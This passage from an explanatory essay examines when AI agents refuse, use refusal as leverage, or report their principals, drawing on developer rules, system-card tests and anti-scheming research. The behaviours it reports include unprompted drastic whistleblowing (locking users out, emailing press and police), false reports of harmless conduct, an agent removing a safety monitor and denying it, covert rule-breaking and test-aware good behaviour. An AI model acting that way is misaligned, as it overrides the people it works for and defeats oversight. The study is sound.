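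Repeated needless refusals and questions also make a model less useful. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiment, a cautious prompt made GPT-4o nearly useless. Under Anthropic's constitution, overcaution has real downsides and refusal is not automatically safe. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything, and much the same happened to the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

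A refusal can be a way of taking control. An agent that will finish the payroll only if the company changes a policy it dislikes is using people's wages as leverage. Anthropic wants Claude's objections to be aimed at not taking part rather than at steering what happens next. The same test could apply to the bookkeeping agent, which may decline to send suspicious payments but shouldn't also freeze the manager's account.

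### An agent that thinks its principal is doing wrong

A human bookkeeper who suspected the manager of wrongdoing could report it as well as decline to take part. In many places the law protects employees who report wrongdoing, and the usual test is whether they had a reasonable belief. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws for the AI industry, defines this as a belief that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances, even if it turns out to be false. The guide also recommends protecting employees who refuse an order to break the law.

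Ganz and Koch recommend a burden of proof that favors the employee in retaliation disputes. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that reporting contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This protection is meant to encourage people to report when they would otherwise keep quiet, and reporting seems worth encouraging. Their guide cites figures from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40 percent of fraud and internal audits exposed 16.5 percent.

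AI models get much less freedom than this. A root-level rule in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec barred a model from making itself an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI kept the decision to report for itself. It monitors use of its models and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the general argument that if models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a vast number of people. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own.

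Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to basically rule this out without authorization, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Anthropic admits that an exemplary professional might act differently. Claude may still object, decline, or use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has opened to it.

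The reasonable belief standard doesn't transfer well to agents. It protects people from punishments such as demotion, which don't apply to an AI model. It also works partly because employees risk their careers by reporting, so most of them think carefully first. An agent risks nothing and can write a report in seconds. The comparison with a reasonable person in the same circumstances is awkward too, because a bookkeeper knows the manager, has heard about the new supplier, and can ask a colleague, while the agent may have seen only 12 invoices.

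### How often models have reported people unprompted

The question became practical in May 2025, when Anthropic described tests of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each release. The testers put the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it command-line access, and told it something like "take initiative". The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

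Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, varied the setup more systematically. They gave agents from several developers an ordinary task, with evidence of staged misconduct among the files, and recorded whether the agents told outsiders without being asked. The rates differed widely between model families. Telling an agent to act morally raised them substantially. They fell when the task was more complicated, and when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it something else to do. Quoting a single reporting rate for a model is therefore misleading, because one sentence in its instructions can change the rate substantially.

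In an October 2025 test, Anthropic used an automated auditing tool called Petri to put models inside fictional organizations with incriminating documents. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario made explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. An investigator would have to read every such report. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding more to the pattern of a story about a cover-up than to any actual harm.

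The behavior persisted into 2026. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in the essay *AIs as Whistleblowers*, Anthropic saw it only in scenarios where the model worked inside an organization that was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic called the behavior unintended. It recommended against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might see what looks like evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing, which is hard advice for a company to follow if its agents read everyone's email.

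### Giving models somewhere to report

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies give the agents they use internally a reporting channel and train them to use it well. As agents take over more of the companies' research, employees may no longer understand the work closely enough to notice misconduct. In the paper's main example, an agent improving a training system finds that an outside account has access to unreleased models. The agent's user granted the access and turned off the alerts. Telling the user would warn the person responsible, so the agent sends the evidence to the company's investigators.

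This departs less from the existing rules than it sounds, because the user is an employee and the company is the principal in the wider sense. A company that sets up a channel has authorized its agents to use it, and Anthropic's constitution already permits agents to use a channel they have been authorized to use.

A channel also changes the costs. In the example of the stolen payments, suppose a discreet internal inquiry does only 3 units of harm to an innocent manager and always stops a guilty one. Reporting is then better than declining when

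3(1 − q) < 5q + (1 − q),

or when q is above 2/7, about 29 percent. With the police as the only option, it was 95 percent. Investigators can find out whether the new supplier exists before they accuse anyone, so the agent's report only has to justify looking into the matter. The advantage vanishes if the investigators answer to the manager. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that an outside channel may be better when misconduct reaches high up, but leaves open when agents should use one.

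The biggest practical problem is false alarms. Suppose a company's agents work through a million sessions a day and 100 of them involve serious wrongdoing. A very good agent notices 90 of those and wrongly reports one in 1,000 of the rest. Investigators then receive about 1,090 reports a day, and only one in 12 is right. For half of the reports to be right, the agent could wrongly report only about one in 11,000 innocent sessions. With so many false reports, investigators are also likely to stop reading carefully, as users do with prompts that ask for their approval.

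Agents can reduce false alarms by checking the records before they report a concern. In one of the essay's examples, an agent notices that someone removed three cases from a safety test and described them as unreliable. It looks up the change, finds that two senior engineers approved it and that better tests replaced the old ones, and reports nothing. This works when the innocent explanation is in the files. An agent can't find an explanation that two people agreed on over the phone, and it usually can't interview anyone without revealing its suspicion.

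Somebody could also plant the evidence. A person who wants to get rid of a colleague might leave a forged memo where an agent will read it, and the agent's report would look more impartial than a rival's accusation. Unlike a police officer applying for a warrant, the forger makes no statement under oath. Investigators should therefore use the report to locate the documents, then establish where they came from.

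Secrecy is another problem, because the agent may need to hide notes and reasoning from the user to avoid alerting a guilty one. *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges that a misaligned model could use this hidden space to scheme, and says the company's monitors should retain access to it. Even with that access, this approach trains models to behave normally in front of a user while secretly building a case, which most safety researchers would prefer models not to practice.

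An internal channel seems worth testing for a few serious and well-defined kinds of misconduct, such as someone copying unreleased models out of the company. Letting agents contact the police or the press on their own judgment does not seem worth testing, given how some of them reacted when the water was clean. Before acting on any reports, a company could plant both realistic misconduct and innocent activity that resembles it among its agents' tasks, and count the false reports.

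### What training on the rules achieves

None of these companies claims that its models always follow its rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before releasing the new version, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers earlier cases. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution and promises to report where its behavior differs.

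A few studies have measured how often models break the rules, which incidents don't reveal. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. Those models are now old, and the study tested what they wrote, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does when it can run a delete command.

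The best evidence that training helps comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025). Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research taught two models to reason before acting about a short set of principles, which forbade covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about it. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, one of the models, o3, acted covertly 13 percent of the time before the training and 0.4 percent afterwards.

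Part of that improvement may not carry over to real work. The trained models more often recognized that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition made them behave better. Models that obey because they suspect a test offer little protection when they believe they are unobserved.

Even if the 0.4 percent figure is accurate, it is high for a widely used agent. If a company's agents met 10,000 similar situations a day, they would act covertly in about 40. An outside check that stopped nine in ten of those actions would let four through, provided it didn't tend to miss the same cases the training missed. Without the training, there would be 1,300 covert actions, and the same check would let 130 through.

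Training and outside checks also suit different limits. A server can block the deletion of an unmerged branch, but it can't detect that Emily wanted only suggestions about her inbox. For limits that nobody wrote down, the model's restraint may be the only protection. Where a program can test a limit, as in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiment, relying on the model's restraint makes little sense.

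OpenAI's 2025 version suggests connecting the two by recording the agreed scope in a structured form that the platform can enforce, with fields for the tools the agent may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend. The model would agree with the user that the trip to London may cost up to $4,000, and the payment system would refuse any charge that went over, whatever the model later believed about the user's wishes.
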